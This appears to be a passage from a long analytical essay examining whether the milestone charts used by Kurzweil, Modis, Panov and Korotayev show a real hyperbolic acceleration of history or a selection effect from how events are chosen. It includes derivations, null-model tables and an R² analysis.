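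The double-exponential law also doesn't produce a straight line. The gaps between milestones barely change at first, then drop from about two billion years to a few decades over a roughly hundredfold range of time, and then level off. A shorter doubling time would move the drop closer to the present, but the milestones before the drop would be evenly spaced.

If a law has a finite rate at the end point, its curve eventually levels off on a log-log plot. Each power of ten on the time axis covers a tenth as many years as the one before, so soon there is too little time left for the gap to change much. The line keeps falling at a slope of 1 only if the rate rises tenfold whenever the remaining time shrinks tenfold. But the charts stop about ten years before the present, so they cannot show whether the line would have levelled off after that.

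### A rate that doubles every decade

If the rate of paradigm shifts had always doubled every decade, as Kurzweil estimated for 2001, it would have doubled 1,000 times in 10,000 years. The rate at the start would have been 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times lower than today's, a factor with 302 digits, compared with eleven for the age of the universe in years. On a milestone line with *k* = 1/2, the gap between milestones 10,000 years before the end point is 5,000 years, which is about 360 times as long as a gap of 14 years, a difference of only eight or nine doublings.

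The durations listed in his essay also rule out a fixed doubling time of ten years. They imply that the rate doubled five or six times between the years 1000 and 2001, increasing by a factor of some tens, whereas a ten-year doubling time would have meant about a hundred doublings.

Kurzweil wrote that the rate was "currently" doubling every decade and that the acceleration was itself growing exponentially, so doublings must have taken longer in the past. The milestone line also implies longer doublings in the past. On a hyperbola, the rate doubles when the remaining time, *x*, halves, so the doubling time is half of *x*. It is two billion years when four billion remain and 5,000 years when 10,000 remain. Kurzweil's doubling time of a decade fits the line only at the moment when 20 years remain.

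The figures in another of Kurzweil's examples are too rounded to distinguish the two laws. In his book, he expects the world to make 20 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000, by 2014, and another 20 in the following seven years. If the intervals kept halving, their sum (14 + 7 + 3.5 + ...) would be 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. If the rate doubled every decade instead, successive blocks of 20 years of progress would take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals also shrink, but their sum has no limit.

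### The dispute over "exponential"

Korotayev criticizes Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential throughout, although an exponential function has no singularity. He finds this puzzling because *The Singularity Is Near* has the milestone charts on pages 17 to 20 and, on pages 22 and 23, a graph of 1/*x* with an accurate explanation of a mathematical singularity. Korotayev thinks the choice of vertical axis made the connection hard to see. The time to next event falls towards the present, but its reciprocal, the rate, rises along the same hyperbola as the graph of 1/*x*. Panov had already plotted the rate in 2003.

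Like Kurzweil, the writer Kevin Kelly mixed up the terms. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he criticized the idea of a singularity but accepted that the milestones showed exponential growth. He wrote that an exponential makes "a perfectly straight line" on a log-log graph, when it actually does so on a lin-log plot.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) correctly stated that a straight line represents exponential growth only on a lin-log plot. He had made the same point months earlier in an email to the blogger Kevin Drum, who printed it in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005). But he didn't say which law a straight line on his own log-log chart would represent. He wrote that the charts were meant only to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated, and they would accelerate under all three laws.

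He also rejected the idea that his singularity was a point of infinity. He explained that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer cannot see. Densities there are large but finite. Others take the word from mathematics. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* says Vinge adopted a term for what happens when a growth rate goes to infinity. *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* gives 1/(*t* − *t*₀) as an example of a real singularity and treats the technological one as a metaphor.

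The choice of law matters for Kelly's main argument, that the singularity is always near. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. On a linear chart it seems to shoot up just before the end, wherever the chart stops, and extending the chart by ten years makes the old steep part look flat. An observer in any century could therefore think the explosion was about to happen. Kurzweil agrees about the shape, but replies that equal doublings can have very different consequences. When the Internet's forerunner grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but growth from 10 million to 20 million changed society.

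Kelly's argument does not work for hyperbolic growth, because the doubling time gets shorter as the singularity date approaches, and an observer who knows the doubling time can calculate how much time is left. If the rate of milestones grows exponentially, Kurzweil's chart contains no special date, and any argument for one has to rest on other evidence, such as his forecasts of computing power. If the rate grows hyperbolically, the chart does contain a special date, but the rate becomes infinite on that date, and Kurzweil says that growth rates will remain finite.

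### Which quantity is growing

The same dates can support different descriptions, depending on what one counts as growth. The simplest quantity is the total number of milestones so far, which rises slowly, as −*C* ln(*t*\* − *t*), where ln is the natural logarithm. With *k* = 1/2, each halving of the remaining time adds one milestone, so getting ten times closer to the end point adds only about 3.3. If the first milestone comes four billion years before the end point, the 28th comes 30 years before it and the 55th comes seven seconds before it. The total becomes infinite only at the end point itself.

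The constant in this formula is smaller than the earlier *C*. For *k* = 1/2, it is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, instead of 2. They differ because 1/*d* is the average rate over a whole gap, and the rate rises during the gap. Assigning that average to the milestone at the start of the gap therefore overstates the rate there. The two constants are nearly equal when *k* is small.

The second quantity is the rate of milestones, which grows as 1/(*t*\* − *t*). The third is the complexity that Modis calculated from the gaps. He plotted it against the milestone's number instead of its date because recent events are too close together for any exponential or logistic function of time to describe. In his exponential fit, each milestone adds about 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, and each gap is about 0.47 times as long as the previous gap.

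This is exponential growth per milestone, but not per year, because the milestones keep coming faster. In Modis's table of future gaps, the exponential fit gives gaps of 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, which add up to less than 26 years. He thought it absurd that people then alive would witness all the change that could ever take place, and took this as evidence for a logistic curve rather than an exponential. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that his pattern could be either the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence of events that ends in a singularity.

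The distinction also applies to Kurzweil's statement that order and complexity grow exponentially in his charts. Suppose that order doubles at regular intervals. If each doubling counts as a milestone, the milestones are evenly spaced and the line is horizontal. If each milestone stands for a fixed amount of added order, the gaps shrink as in the exponential column above, which doesn't produce a straight line on a log-log plot either. To fit the sloping line in his charts, order would have to grow by a constant factor per milestone while the milestones came closer together as the line describes. Order would then grow faster than exponentially in time, and "exponentially" would be correct only for an axis that counts milestones instead of years.

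In the table below, *y* is the quantity that grows, *N* is the total number of milestones, *n* is the number of a particular milestone, and *r*, *b*, *a* and *C* are constants.

| Growth law | Differential equation | Axes that make it a straight line | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | d*y*/d*t* = *ry* | Ordinary time, logarithm of *y* | No |
| Double-exponential | d*y*/d*t* = *by* ln *y* | Ordinary time, logarithm of the logarithm of *y* | No |
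| Hyperbolic, such as the rate of milestones | d*y*/d*t* = *y*²/*C* | Logarithm of *t*\* − *t*, logarithm of *y* | Yes, at *t*\* |
| Logarithmic, such as the total number of milestones | d*N*/d*t* = *C*/(*t*\* − *t*) | Logarithm of *t*\* − *t*, ordinary *N* | Yes, at *t*\* |
| Exponential per milestone, such as Modis's complexity | d*y*/d*n* = *ay* | Ordinary milestone number, logarithm of *y* | Yes, if the gaps shrink by a constant factor |

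## How choosing events from the present produces the line

Events that come faster and faster along a hyperbola satisfy *d* = *kx*, which is a straight line of slope 1 on a log-log plot. Events that a compiler has spaced evenly along a logarithmic timeline satisfy the same equation, even if nothing has sped up. In that case the line is a selection effect, which means it comes from how people chose the data rather than from what the data describe.

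### A timeline in powers of ten

The blog Deep Freeze 9 published a short proof of this in January 2006, a few months after Kurzweil's book came out. The post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), starts from a ruler whose ticks stand for 10 years ago, 100 years ago, 1,000 years ago and so on. Suppose a compiler spreads events evenly along it. If one event happened *x* years ago and the next one *x*′ years ago, even spacing means that

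log *x* − log *x*′ = constant

The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of their ratio, so *x*′/*x* is also constant. Call this ratio *r*. The time to next event is then

*d* = *x* − *x*′ = *x* − *rx* = (1 − *r*)*x*

This is *d* = *kx*, where *k* = 1 − *r*. The proof does not depend on what the events were or how fast anything was changing.

The effect can be large, as in an invented town where exactly one memorable thing has happened every year for 10,000 years. A historian with room for seven events chooses one from ten years ago, then two for each tenfold increase in age.

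| Years ago | Time to next event | Gap as a share of years ago | Events left out in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,838 | 68% | 6,837 |
| 3,162 | 2,162 | 68% | 2,161 |
| 1,000 | 684 | 68% | 683 |
| 316 | 216 | 68% | 215 |
| 100 | 68 | 68% | 67 |
| 32 | 22 | 68% | 21 |
| 10 | – | – | – |

On a log-log plot, the six gaps make a perfectly straight line with a slope of 1. They shrink more than 300-fold, although the town has changed at the same pace throughout. A made-up case like this, built without the claimed law, is called a null model. It shows the pattern that selection alone would produce. All the apparent acceleration comes from the historian leaving out thousands of early events but only a few dozen recent ones.

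The same arithmetic applies to the real lists. Modis's list has 24 steps from the origin of life to the milestone for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy. Over those steps, time before present shrinks from four billion years to 50 years, a factor of 80 million. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale would each shrink it by a factor of 2.13, very close to the growth per milestone in Modis's exponential fit. Panov's list has 18 steps from the origin of life to 1950. Equal steps would give a factor of 2.75, and he reports 2.67. The two factors therefore differ mainly because Panov named fewer events. If a compiler decides to cover every power of ten, the length of the list largely determines *k*.

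### Why a compiler might space events this way

The blogger thinks that someone who writes a history of everything wants the list to cover an enormous stretch of time and to include some recent events, so that it means something to a present-day reader. Showing both on one timeline requires a logarithmic scale, which scientists use routinely. Someone who didn't need to include recent events could have used an ordinary scale.

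Compilers can also produce the spacing without meaning to, by merging old events and separating new ones. The post suggests that someone in 1600 would have named as many world-changing events from the previous hundred years as someone today would name for the twentieth century. A present-day compiler reduces the sixteenth century to "the Reformation" but lists radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors, the Internet and the human genome. Among the canonical milestones, the printing press, the European discovery of America and the scientific method share one entry, while the years from 1900 to 2000 have three.

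An earlier post on the same blog, *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), calls this habit the "Special Present Fallacy" and compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Part of the habit is reasonable, though, because recent events have left far more evidence and a compiler can't list an event that left no trace.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier suspected a more deliberate choice. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (Lanier, 2001), which first appeared in November 2000, he asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" with points that fit the curve he wanted. Lanier noted that someone could just as easily make space exploration appear to be winding down by plotting Sputnik, the Apollo missions, the space shuttle and then the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s. He had heard opponents of NASA's budget argue this way, and he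 considered their extrapolation as meaningless as Kurzweil's.

### Revolutions at halving intervals

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a line of his own and then wondered whether it was real. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he measured history in lifetimes of 80 years, counting back from 2040, and found that the subjects of the main chapters in history books fall at 512 lifetimes, then 256, 128 and so on, halving each time.

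| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Developments |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing, Sumer and Egypt |
| 32 | 500 BC | Greek science and democracy, major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, Reformation |
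| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

Schmidhuber allows each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent", but some entries are off by more than that. The Reformation began in 1517, which is 523 years before 2040 instead of the required 640, an error of 18 per cent. Each entry also combines several developments, so at least one of them is usually close to the required date.

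Schmidhuber had earlier found a similar pattern in computing. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, Charles Babbage's programmable computer from the 1830s, the theory of computation and the first working program-controlled computers from the 1930s and early 1940s, and the Web from 1990. The intervals are roughly two centuries, one century and half a century. He leaves out the transistor because he treats the change from relays to transistors and microchips as predictable, incremental progress. The canonical set includes it as one of the great turning points in the history of the universe. Both judgments are defensible, but if he added the transistor to his list, the intervals would no longer halve.

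Schmidhuber tells readers to take his list "with a grain of salt". He was born in 1963 and says he very much wants to see history converge, but perhaps should not expect to live long past 2040. This could lead him to notice patterns that suit him and ignore others. He adds that the historians Kurzweil relies on are all contemporary and may share the same bias.

To show how the bias might work, he imagines a historian in 1525. Western printing had begun around 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 96 years, and history would converge in 1540. The historian could have supported this prediction with other recent events that seemed important then but are now mostly forgotten.

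Schmidhuber suggests that the cause may be a general rule of memory that applies to individuals, societies and their history books. Under this rule, people give equal amounts of memory to successive time spans, each twice as long as the next more recent one. The period between two and four lifetimes ago gets as much memory as the period between four and eight. Only a few important memories survive the compression of the longer spans. If each span keeps one milestone, time before present halves with every step, which gives the milestone line with *k* = 1/2. Schmidhuber thinks this could explain why there have always been prophets who believed the end was near.

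He also mentions a second rule, which he considers similar, that the total memory for everything older than *n* years shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. But the two rules would give different lines. Under the first, the gaps between milestones grow in proportion to their age, *x*, so the slope is 1, as in the published charts. Under the second, the gaps grow as *x*², so the slope is 2, which doesn't match the charts.

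In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2006) notes that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. The milestones nearest the present, which make history seem to converge, are therefore the least certain.

### Modis's own doubts

Modis raised the same objection to his own milestones, playing devil's advocate in an afterthought to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). An acquaintance had told him that he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the Internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook or the Internet was. He wrote that the further back one searches for important events, the fewer stand out in society's collective memory, and that this "by itself would suffice to explain" the pattern of his milestones. People in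 any period would then feel that they were approaching a singularity, and the feeling would have nothing to do with 2045 or any other year.

He repeated the passage thirteen years later in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, where he says he got it into the 2012 book despite the editor's vehement objections. This time he also answered it, arguing that if one selects only a handful of supremely important milestones from 700,000 years, they should stay important over time. His forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and people are unlikely to have forgotten a milestone of that rank in so short a period. He is also unlikely to have missed a recent one, since people recognized most of them immediately, as with the Internet and AI.

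These replies support his forecast more than they support the long line, most of which lies before the Renaissance. They also address missing milestones, while the Facebook story is about counting too many recent ones. Someone compiling a list can discover that mistake only later, when an event that once seemed to change the world turns out to matter less.

### What the selection argument leaves open

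The points slope only if the dates get closer together towards the present. If a milestone had occurred every 100 million years since life began, the points would form a horizontal line, even on logarithmic axes. The dates may get closer together because milestones became more frequent or because the compiler chose more of the recent ones.

A compiler doesn't have to space events exactly evenly to get a slope, though. On a finished list, the next milestone has to come before the present, so *d* is never larger than *x*. For example, a milestone from 50 years ago can't have a gap of 1,000 years after it. The area above the line *d* = *x* is therefore always empty, and a list with a few events from every power of ten fills a band just below it. This band is roughly parallel to the line, although its points scatter more than evenly spaced events would.

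The proof shows that selection can produce the line, but not that it did. If the rate of milestones had grown hyperbolically, fair compilers would have listed the same dates. The proof also doesn't show that change has been steady, because a compiler who spaces events evenly on a logarithmic scale gets the line whether the true rate of change was constant, rising slowly or rising exponentially. If compilers chose the milestones this way, the line contains no information about the true rate.

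Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole pattern. The gap to the next milestone is nearly 1.9 billion years after the origin of life, but only 45 years after the 1950 milestone. If equally important events had occurred at a steady rate, compilers would have had to be about 40 million times as selective about the early period to produce this difference. Such strong selection is more plausible for the era of microbes, whose history is known only in outline, than for the last few thousand years. Selection and a real acceleration could also both have contributed to the pattern.

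### A test with older lists

Lists from earlier centuries could distinguish the two explanations. If selection causes the pattern, each gap is proportional to the time between the event and the year the compiler was writing, whereas if history follows a hyperbola, the time is measured to a singularity date that is the same for every compiler.

A list from 1525 could help show whether selection or a real singularity produces the line, which modern lists can't do because their compilers wrote only a few decades before the supposed singularity. If *k* = 1/2 and the list includes an event from 1475, selection should put the next event 25 years later, in 1500, halfway to the compiler's present. If there were a real singularity in 2030, 555 years after the event, the next one should come after about 278 years, in 1753, so the compiler would have had nothing to list after 1475.

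Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 and the blogger's compiler of 1600 are imaginary, but Henry Adams is a real example. In 1909 he divided the history of thought into ever shorter phases that ended in 1921, twelve years later. We would expect this if people choose events from the present, but it is weak evidence because Adams calculated the later phases with his square-root rule instead of basing them on a list of events.

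Lanier gives another example from his childhood in the 1960s, when many people felt that social change was speeding up towards a climax. He lists the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. He says a graph of these would have pointed to a singularity around 1969. He adds that nobody drew such a graph at the time, so this example is also a reconstruction.

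A proper test would need many world histories from different centuries and a fixed rule for counting the events or pages devoted to each period. The results could also contradict both explanations. If a chronicle from 1500 had more pages on biblical times than on its own century, Schmidhuber's rule of memory would not be universal, and history would not be accelerating towards 2030.

### The case for a real acceleration

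Defenders of the line rely mainly on the agreement between lists. Korotayev treats the fits as evidence of real regularities in the large-scale evolution of life and society because Modis and Panov independently arrived at almost the same curve. If each had invented his own pattern, the two would probably not match.

Selection would make even independently compiled lists agree. Two compilers who count back from about 2000 and include events at every power of ten in years before the present will get nearly the same line, even if their lists have no events in common. The agreement would be more impressive if the compilers had chosen the same events, or if one of them had lived in another century.

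A better reply is that some of the shortening of intervals is hard to deny, whichever list of events one uses. Freethought Blogs' *Humanity's recent surge* (2011) asks why hunter-gatherers took more than 100,000 years to invent farming, while less than a century passed between the first airplane and the passenger jet. Stone tools kept much the same form for hundreds of thousands of years, whereas electronic devices become outdated within a decade. Archaeologists can compare the objects without first deciding which inventions were milestones.

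Most prehistoric wood, hides, songs and languages have vanished, so prehistoric life changed more than the surviving stone tools show. But the Old Stone Age would need an extraordinary number of lost inventions to match the pace of the twentieth century. This is strong evidence that technology changes faster now than it did in prehistory. It does not show that the change followed a hyperbola, or that the same law governed the evolution of cells and mammals.

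### Counting thousands of innovations

A longer list should depend less on its compiler's idea of the greatest events. The physicist Jonathan Huebner used one in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), and his count seemed to contradict the usual story of acceleration. His source was a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 important events in the history of science and technology. Huebner took the 7,198 events since the middle of the fifteenth century and divided the number per year by the world's population. He called the result the rate of innovation, meaning how much an average person contributes to new technology each year.

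If technology had no limit, Huebner argued, this rate should rise exponentially, because inventors have more and more earlier work to build on. Instead it rose until the nineteenth century and then fell throughout the twentieth. The highest point for a single decade was around 1845. He fitted a modified bell curve to the yearly data:

*r* = 15.11 *P*^0.3078 exp{−0.00001732 [*P*^0.3078 (*t* − 1832)]²}

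Here *r* is the number of events per year per billion people, *P* is the world population in billions and *t* is the year. A growing population makes the bell taller and narrower, and moves its peak from 1832 to 1873. With Huebner's population figures, the curve gives almost 16 events per year per billion people in 1900 and about six in 2000.

The total number of innovations can rise even as the number per head falls. Multiplying the curve by the population gives about 26 events a year in 1900 and 36 in 2000, an increase of roughly 40 per cent. This is far less than the milestone line implies, since on a hyperbola ending in 2030 the rate of events would have more than quadrupled during the twentieth century.

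Huebner concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit, beyond which further advances would be possible but not worth their cost. He estimated that the world had reached 85 per cent of this limit in 2004 and would reach 95 per cent in 2038. He also thought the human brain might be the limit, in which case artificial intelligence, among other inventions, could raise the rate of innovation again.

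As a check, he counted the patents that the US Patent Office issued to American residents each year per head of the American population. This rate peaked in 1916, but how far it has fallen since depends a good deal on the end date. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reported that the rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75 per cent of the peak by 1999. The futurist John Smart, whose review is discussed in stbalbach's MetaFilter thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), used newer figures and found the rate back at 95 per cent of a peak that he placed in 1914. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* adds that patent law changed a lot over the period, so patents from 1916 and 1999 may not be comparable.

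The count of events has more support. The same article describes work from 2012 in which a researcher named Woodley compared Huebner's index with others compiled for different purposes. Huebner's index had a correlation of 0.865 with figures from *Human Accomplishment*, a survey of achievement by the American writer Charles Murray. According to City A.M.'s *Innovation alarm bells should not be ignored*, Murray also found a decline per head between 1850 and 1950. The fall therefore appears in more than one source, although the compilers may share the same sense of what counts as important.

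Critics offered several explanations for the decline. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that the people who produce innovations make up a shrinking share of the world's population. If so, the rate of innovation per person could fall even if each innovator were as productive as ever. Huebner had anticipated this objection. Much of the world's population growth was in poor countries that contributed little to new technology, which was one reason he also used American patents.

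Smart suggested that innovation may level off as people satisfy their basic needs and turn to personal growth. Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a reprint of a *New Scientist* article, includes another objection, that machines now make many innovations that people don't notice. If so, no list can measure the change, because a list can include only what someone has noticed.

Huebner thought he had, if anything, understated the decline. The reference book has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and he suspected that most of them were minor improvements on existing technology. This looks like the bias towards recent events expected under the selection argument, yet the rate per head still falls. But if the book's editors had limited pages and gave each recent decade about the same amount of space, the number of events per year would stay the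 same while the population grew, and the rate per head would fall. Huebner's decline could then be an artefact of how events were selected, as the milestone line could be.

### More people, more milestones

Huebner divided by population to measure how inventive the average person was. The Deep Freeze 9 blogger used population to explain the milestone line itself. *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* compares the rate of canonical milestones with world population over the last two thousand years and finds that both have the same slope on a log-log plot. The rate per person has therefore stayed roughly constant, at about two milestones per century for every billion people. If more people have more ideas, milestones should come faster as the population grows, even if complexity does not feed on itself.

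The dates Modis published in 2012 support the proportion better than they support the exact figure. He puts one milestone at about 440 BC and the next at AD 560, a rate of 0.1 per century. He estimates that 150 million people were alive at the time of Christ, so the rate was about 0.7 per century per billion people. The gap after 1900 is 50 years, a rate of two per century for 1.6 billion people, or about 1.2 per billion. The rate of milestones therefore rose twentyfold between the two periods, but the rate per person less than doubled.

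Unlike selection, this explanation accepts that the acceleration was real. It also gives compilers a good reason to pick more events from recent centuries. A chart in *The Economist*, reproduced by Freethought Blogs, covers the last two thousand years and assumes that two people make twice as much history as one. By this measure, more than 28 per cent of all history since the birth of Christ took place in the twentieth century, which was a twentieth of the time. Three of the six canonical milestones in those two thousand years date from 1900 or later. That is a larger share than population alone would suggest, but six events are too few for the difference to mean much.

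Population can't explain the milestones that predate humans, which are about half of the canonical set. To explain the complete series, the blogger turned to how the milestones were chosen. In the second post, a straight line fitted to Modis's data on ordinary axes accounted for 70 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.7), which the blogger considered surprisingly good for such rough data. On ordinary axes, though, a few milestones that are billions of years old largely determine the result.

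The blogger suspected that population was the main cause in historical times and that selection added to the effect, but thought the data too sparse and arbitrary to separate the two. The two explanations lead to different predictions, though. If milestones depend on the number of people, their rate should level off when the population does, whereas if they depend on how compilers remember the past, the events on every new list will crowd towards the year it was written.

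## What a near-perfect statistical fit shows

Korotayev's near-perfect fits are the most impressive evidence for a law of acceleration, but they are much less remarkable than they look. He fitted a hyperbola to the canonical milestones and to Panov's revolutions, and both fits had an R² of 0.999. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted curve accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1. Dates scattered at random along a logarithmic timeline would have an R² of about 0.96.

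### Korotayev's regressions

Korotayev worked with rates instead of gaps. His version of the canonical set starts with the Milky Way, ten billion years ago, and its 27 dates give 26 gaps. For Panov's list he took the middle of any range of dates, and used the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991 only to mark the end of the last gap. He then fitted the equation

*y* = *C*/*x*^β

Here *y* is the rate of milestones per year, *x* is the number of years before the singularity date, and *C* and β are constants. If β is 1, the curve is a hyperbola.

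Korotayev chose the singularity date by least squares. For each candidate date, this method fits a straight line to the logarithms of *x* and *y* and adds up the squared distances between the points and the line. It then selects the date with the smallest total. Korotayev (2024) gives the results to four decimal places in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*.

| | Canonical milestones | Biospheric revolutions |
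|---|---|---|
| Singularity date (*t*\*) | 2029 | 2027 |
| Exponent (β) | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Constant (*C*) | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

Korotayev had expected the two equations to be fairly similar, but was astonished by how close they were. The exponents impressed him even more than the dates, because both were so close to 1 that he could replace them with 1 and use the simplest possible hyperbola. Modis and Panov had not tried to fit this equation, so they could not have adjusted their lists to suit it, which helped overcome Korotayev's doubts. He was more cautious about the dates. Heinz von Foerster's curve for world population also gave 2027, but Korotayev attributed much of that agreement to coincidence.

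A curve with an R² of 0.999 can still miss individual gaps by more than a tenth of a per cent. The table below compares some actual gaps in the canonical set with those predicted by Korotayev's equation.

| Milestone | Actual gap (years) | Gap from the equation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 2 billion | 2.1 billion |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 71 million | 108 million |
| First stone tools | 1.65 million | 1.12 million |
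| Agriculture | 6,093 | 5,520 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 314 | 282 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 | 39 |

The equation is typically off by about 20 per cent, and by about 50 per cent for the first mammals. These errors barely affect R² because they are tiny compared with the range of the gaps. The longest gap, six billion years, is more than 100 million times as long as the shortest.

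R² is also a poor guide to the singularity date. Repeating the regression on the canonical milestones with other dates gives an R² of 0.9988 for 2010, 0.9989 for 2045 and 0.9984 for 2100. Least squares does give a best date, but dates decades earlier or later fit almost as well. Milestones more than 10,000 years old barely affect the estimate, because moving the date by 50 years changes their *x* by less than half a per cent. Panov used a different method on his own list, which includes the event of 1991, and got 2004.

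### What R² would be without a law

To judge an R² of 0.999, one needs to know what R² would be if no law connected the milestones. The following original calculation places 27 events at random on a logarithmic timeline covering the same span as the canonical dates.

With the end point at 2029, the first milestone is ten billion years away and the last is 34 years away. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these distances is 19.5. Dividing by 26 steps gives an average spacing of 0.75, so each milestone is on average 2.1 times closer to the end point than the one before.

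If the next milestone lies a logarithmic distance *s* further along, its distance from the end point is *xe*^(−*s*). The gap between the two is therefore

*d* = *x*(1 − *e*^(−*s*))

and taking logarithms gives

ln *d* = ln *x* + ln(1 − *e*^(−*s*))

The first term on the right is the straight line. The second is the scatter around it, which depends only on the spacing, not on the milestone's age. R² comes from comparing the variances of the two terms, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

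When events fall at random, *s* follows an exponential distribution, in which short spacings are common and long ones rare. If the average spacing were exactly 1, the fraction *d*/*x* would be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the variance of its logarithm would be 1. For an average spacing of 0.75, the variance is

ψ₁(1) − ψ₁(1 + 1/0.75) = 1.64 − 0.53 = 1.11

where ψ₁ is the trigamma function, a standard function in statistics.

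The variance of ln *x* is far larger. The 26 gaps start between ten billion and 79 years before 2029, a range of 18.7 in natural logarithms. Points spread uniformly over a range *L* have a variance of *L*²/12, which here is 29. So

R² = 29 / (29 + 1.11) = 0.96

The same steps for Panov's list also give 0.96. The regression uses the rate 1/*d* instead of *d*, but this only changes the sign of the logarithm and does not affect R².

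So a straight line would account for 96 per cent of the variation in a list with quite irregular gaps and no underlying law. The high R² comes mostly from the length of the timeline. Extending the timeline by ten more powers of ten would raise R² further, even if the scatter around the line stayed the same.

The calculation assumes only that the chosen dates are equally likely to fall anywhere on the logarithmic timeline. A high R² does show the undisputed fact that the dates on the list get closer together.

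### Why the real lists score higher

However, the difference between 0.96 and 0.999 is larger than it looks. The scatter around the line has a variance of 1.11 in the random case but only 0.037 in the canonical set, thirty times smaller. In a random list, about eleven of the 26 gaps would be shorter than a third of the remaining time, whereas the real gaps all lie between 34 and 75 per cent of it. Chance alone is therefore a bad explanation of the canonical milestones, and Korotayev is right that the dates form a strikingly regular series.

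The simplest version of the law doesn't predict a fit of 0.999 either. In that version, milestones arrive at a hyperbolic rate, *C*/(*t*\* − *t*), but each one comes at a random moment, as discoveries and asteroid impacts might. On a logarithmic timeline counted back from the singularity date, such events fall at random with the same average density everywhere. This is the case just calculated, so a fair list of them would also score about 0.96. For history itself to produce 0.999, the law would have to govern the spacing of individual milestones as well as their average rate. Panov's geometric series specifies this spacing, but it requires something to delay the next revolution when the last one has only just happened.

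Regular spacing can have a more ordinary cause in how the milestones were chosen. Modis chose his logarithmic buckets so that each held one cluster of dates, which kept milestones from falling close together and left no long stretch empty. The next table shows how much difference such a procedure makes, assuming 26 steps of the same average size as before.

| How the dates fall on the logarithmic timeline | Variance of the scatter | R² |
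|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| One at random in each of a row of equal buckets | 0.17 | 0.994 |
| One at random in the middle two-thirds of each bucket | 0.04 | 0.9986 |
| The canonical milestones | 0.037 | 0.9989 |
| Perfectly evenly | 0 | 1 |

The third row roughly imitates what Modis did, since a cluster's peak is more likely to lie near the middle of its bucket than at the edge. Its score nearly matches the real one, even though it includes no law of history.

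Panov did not use buckets, so his score needs another explanation. His gaps are about as regular as Modis's, ranging from 38 to 80 per cent of the remaining time. He may have done by hand what Modis did with a histogram, merging events that were close together and filling long blank stretches. His Neolithic revolution, for example, covers three thousand years, and his early modern revolution combines factories, printing and a change in culture. This could plausibly explain his score of 0.9991, but nobody has checked by observing someone compile such a list. Panov's own explanation, that evolution moves in phases of steadily shrinking length, would produce the same score.

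### What the constant *C* records

The close agreement between the two equations is harder to dismiss than R² alone because it involves three numbers. Each of those numbers has a simpler explanation than a law of evolution.

The exponent is near 1 whenever a list has about the same number of events in each power of ten. The evenly spaced and random lists described above would both produce an exponent near 1, whatever the events were.

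The constant *C* is mostly a measure of how many events the compiler allowed. If each gap takes up a fraction *k* of the remaining time, *C* equals 1/*k*, and the number of milestones in each power of ten is

ln 10 / −ln(1 − 1/*C*)

The table gives some examples. Its last column shows how many steps it would take to get from four billion years before the end point to 40 years before it.

| *C* | Gap as a share of remaining time | Milestones per power of ten | Steps from 4 billion years to 40 |
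|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 2.1 | 17 |
| 2 | 50% | 3.3 | 27 |
| 3 | 33% | 5.7 | 45 |
| 5 | 20% | 10.3 | 83 |
| 10 | 10% | 21.9 | 175 |

A list of 20 to 30 events from the whole history of life gives a *C* close to 2, while a list of 84 events spaced in the same way would give 5. A *C* of 2 means that major shifts came about once a century around 1800, and a *C* of 5 means that they came two and a half times as often. Neither figure is wrong, but both reflect the length of the list as much as the pace of change in the nineteenth century.

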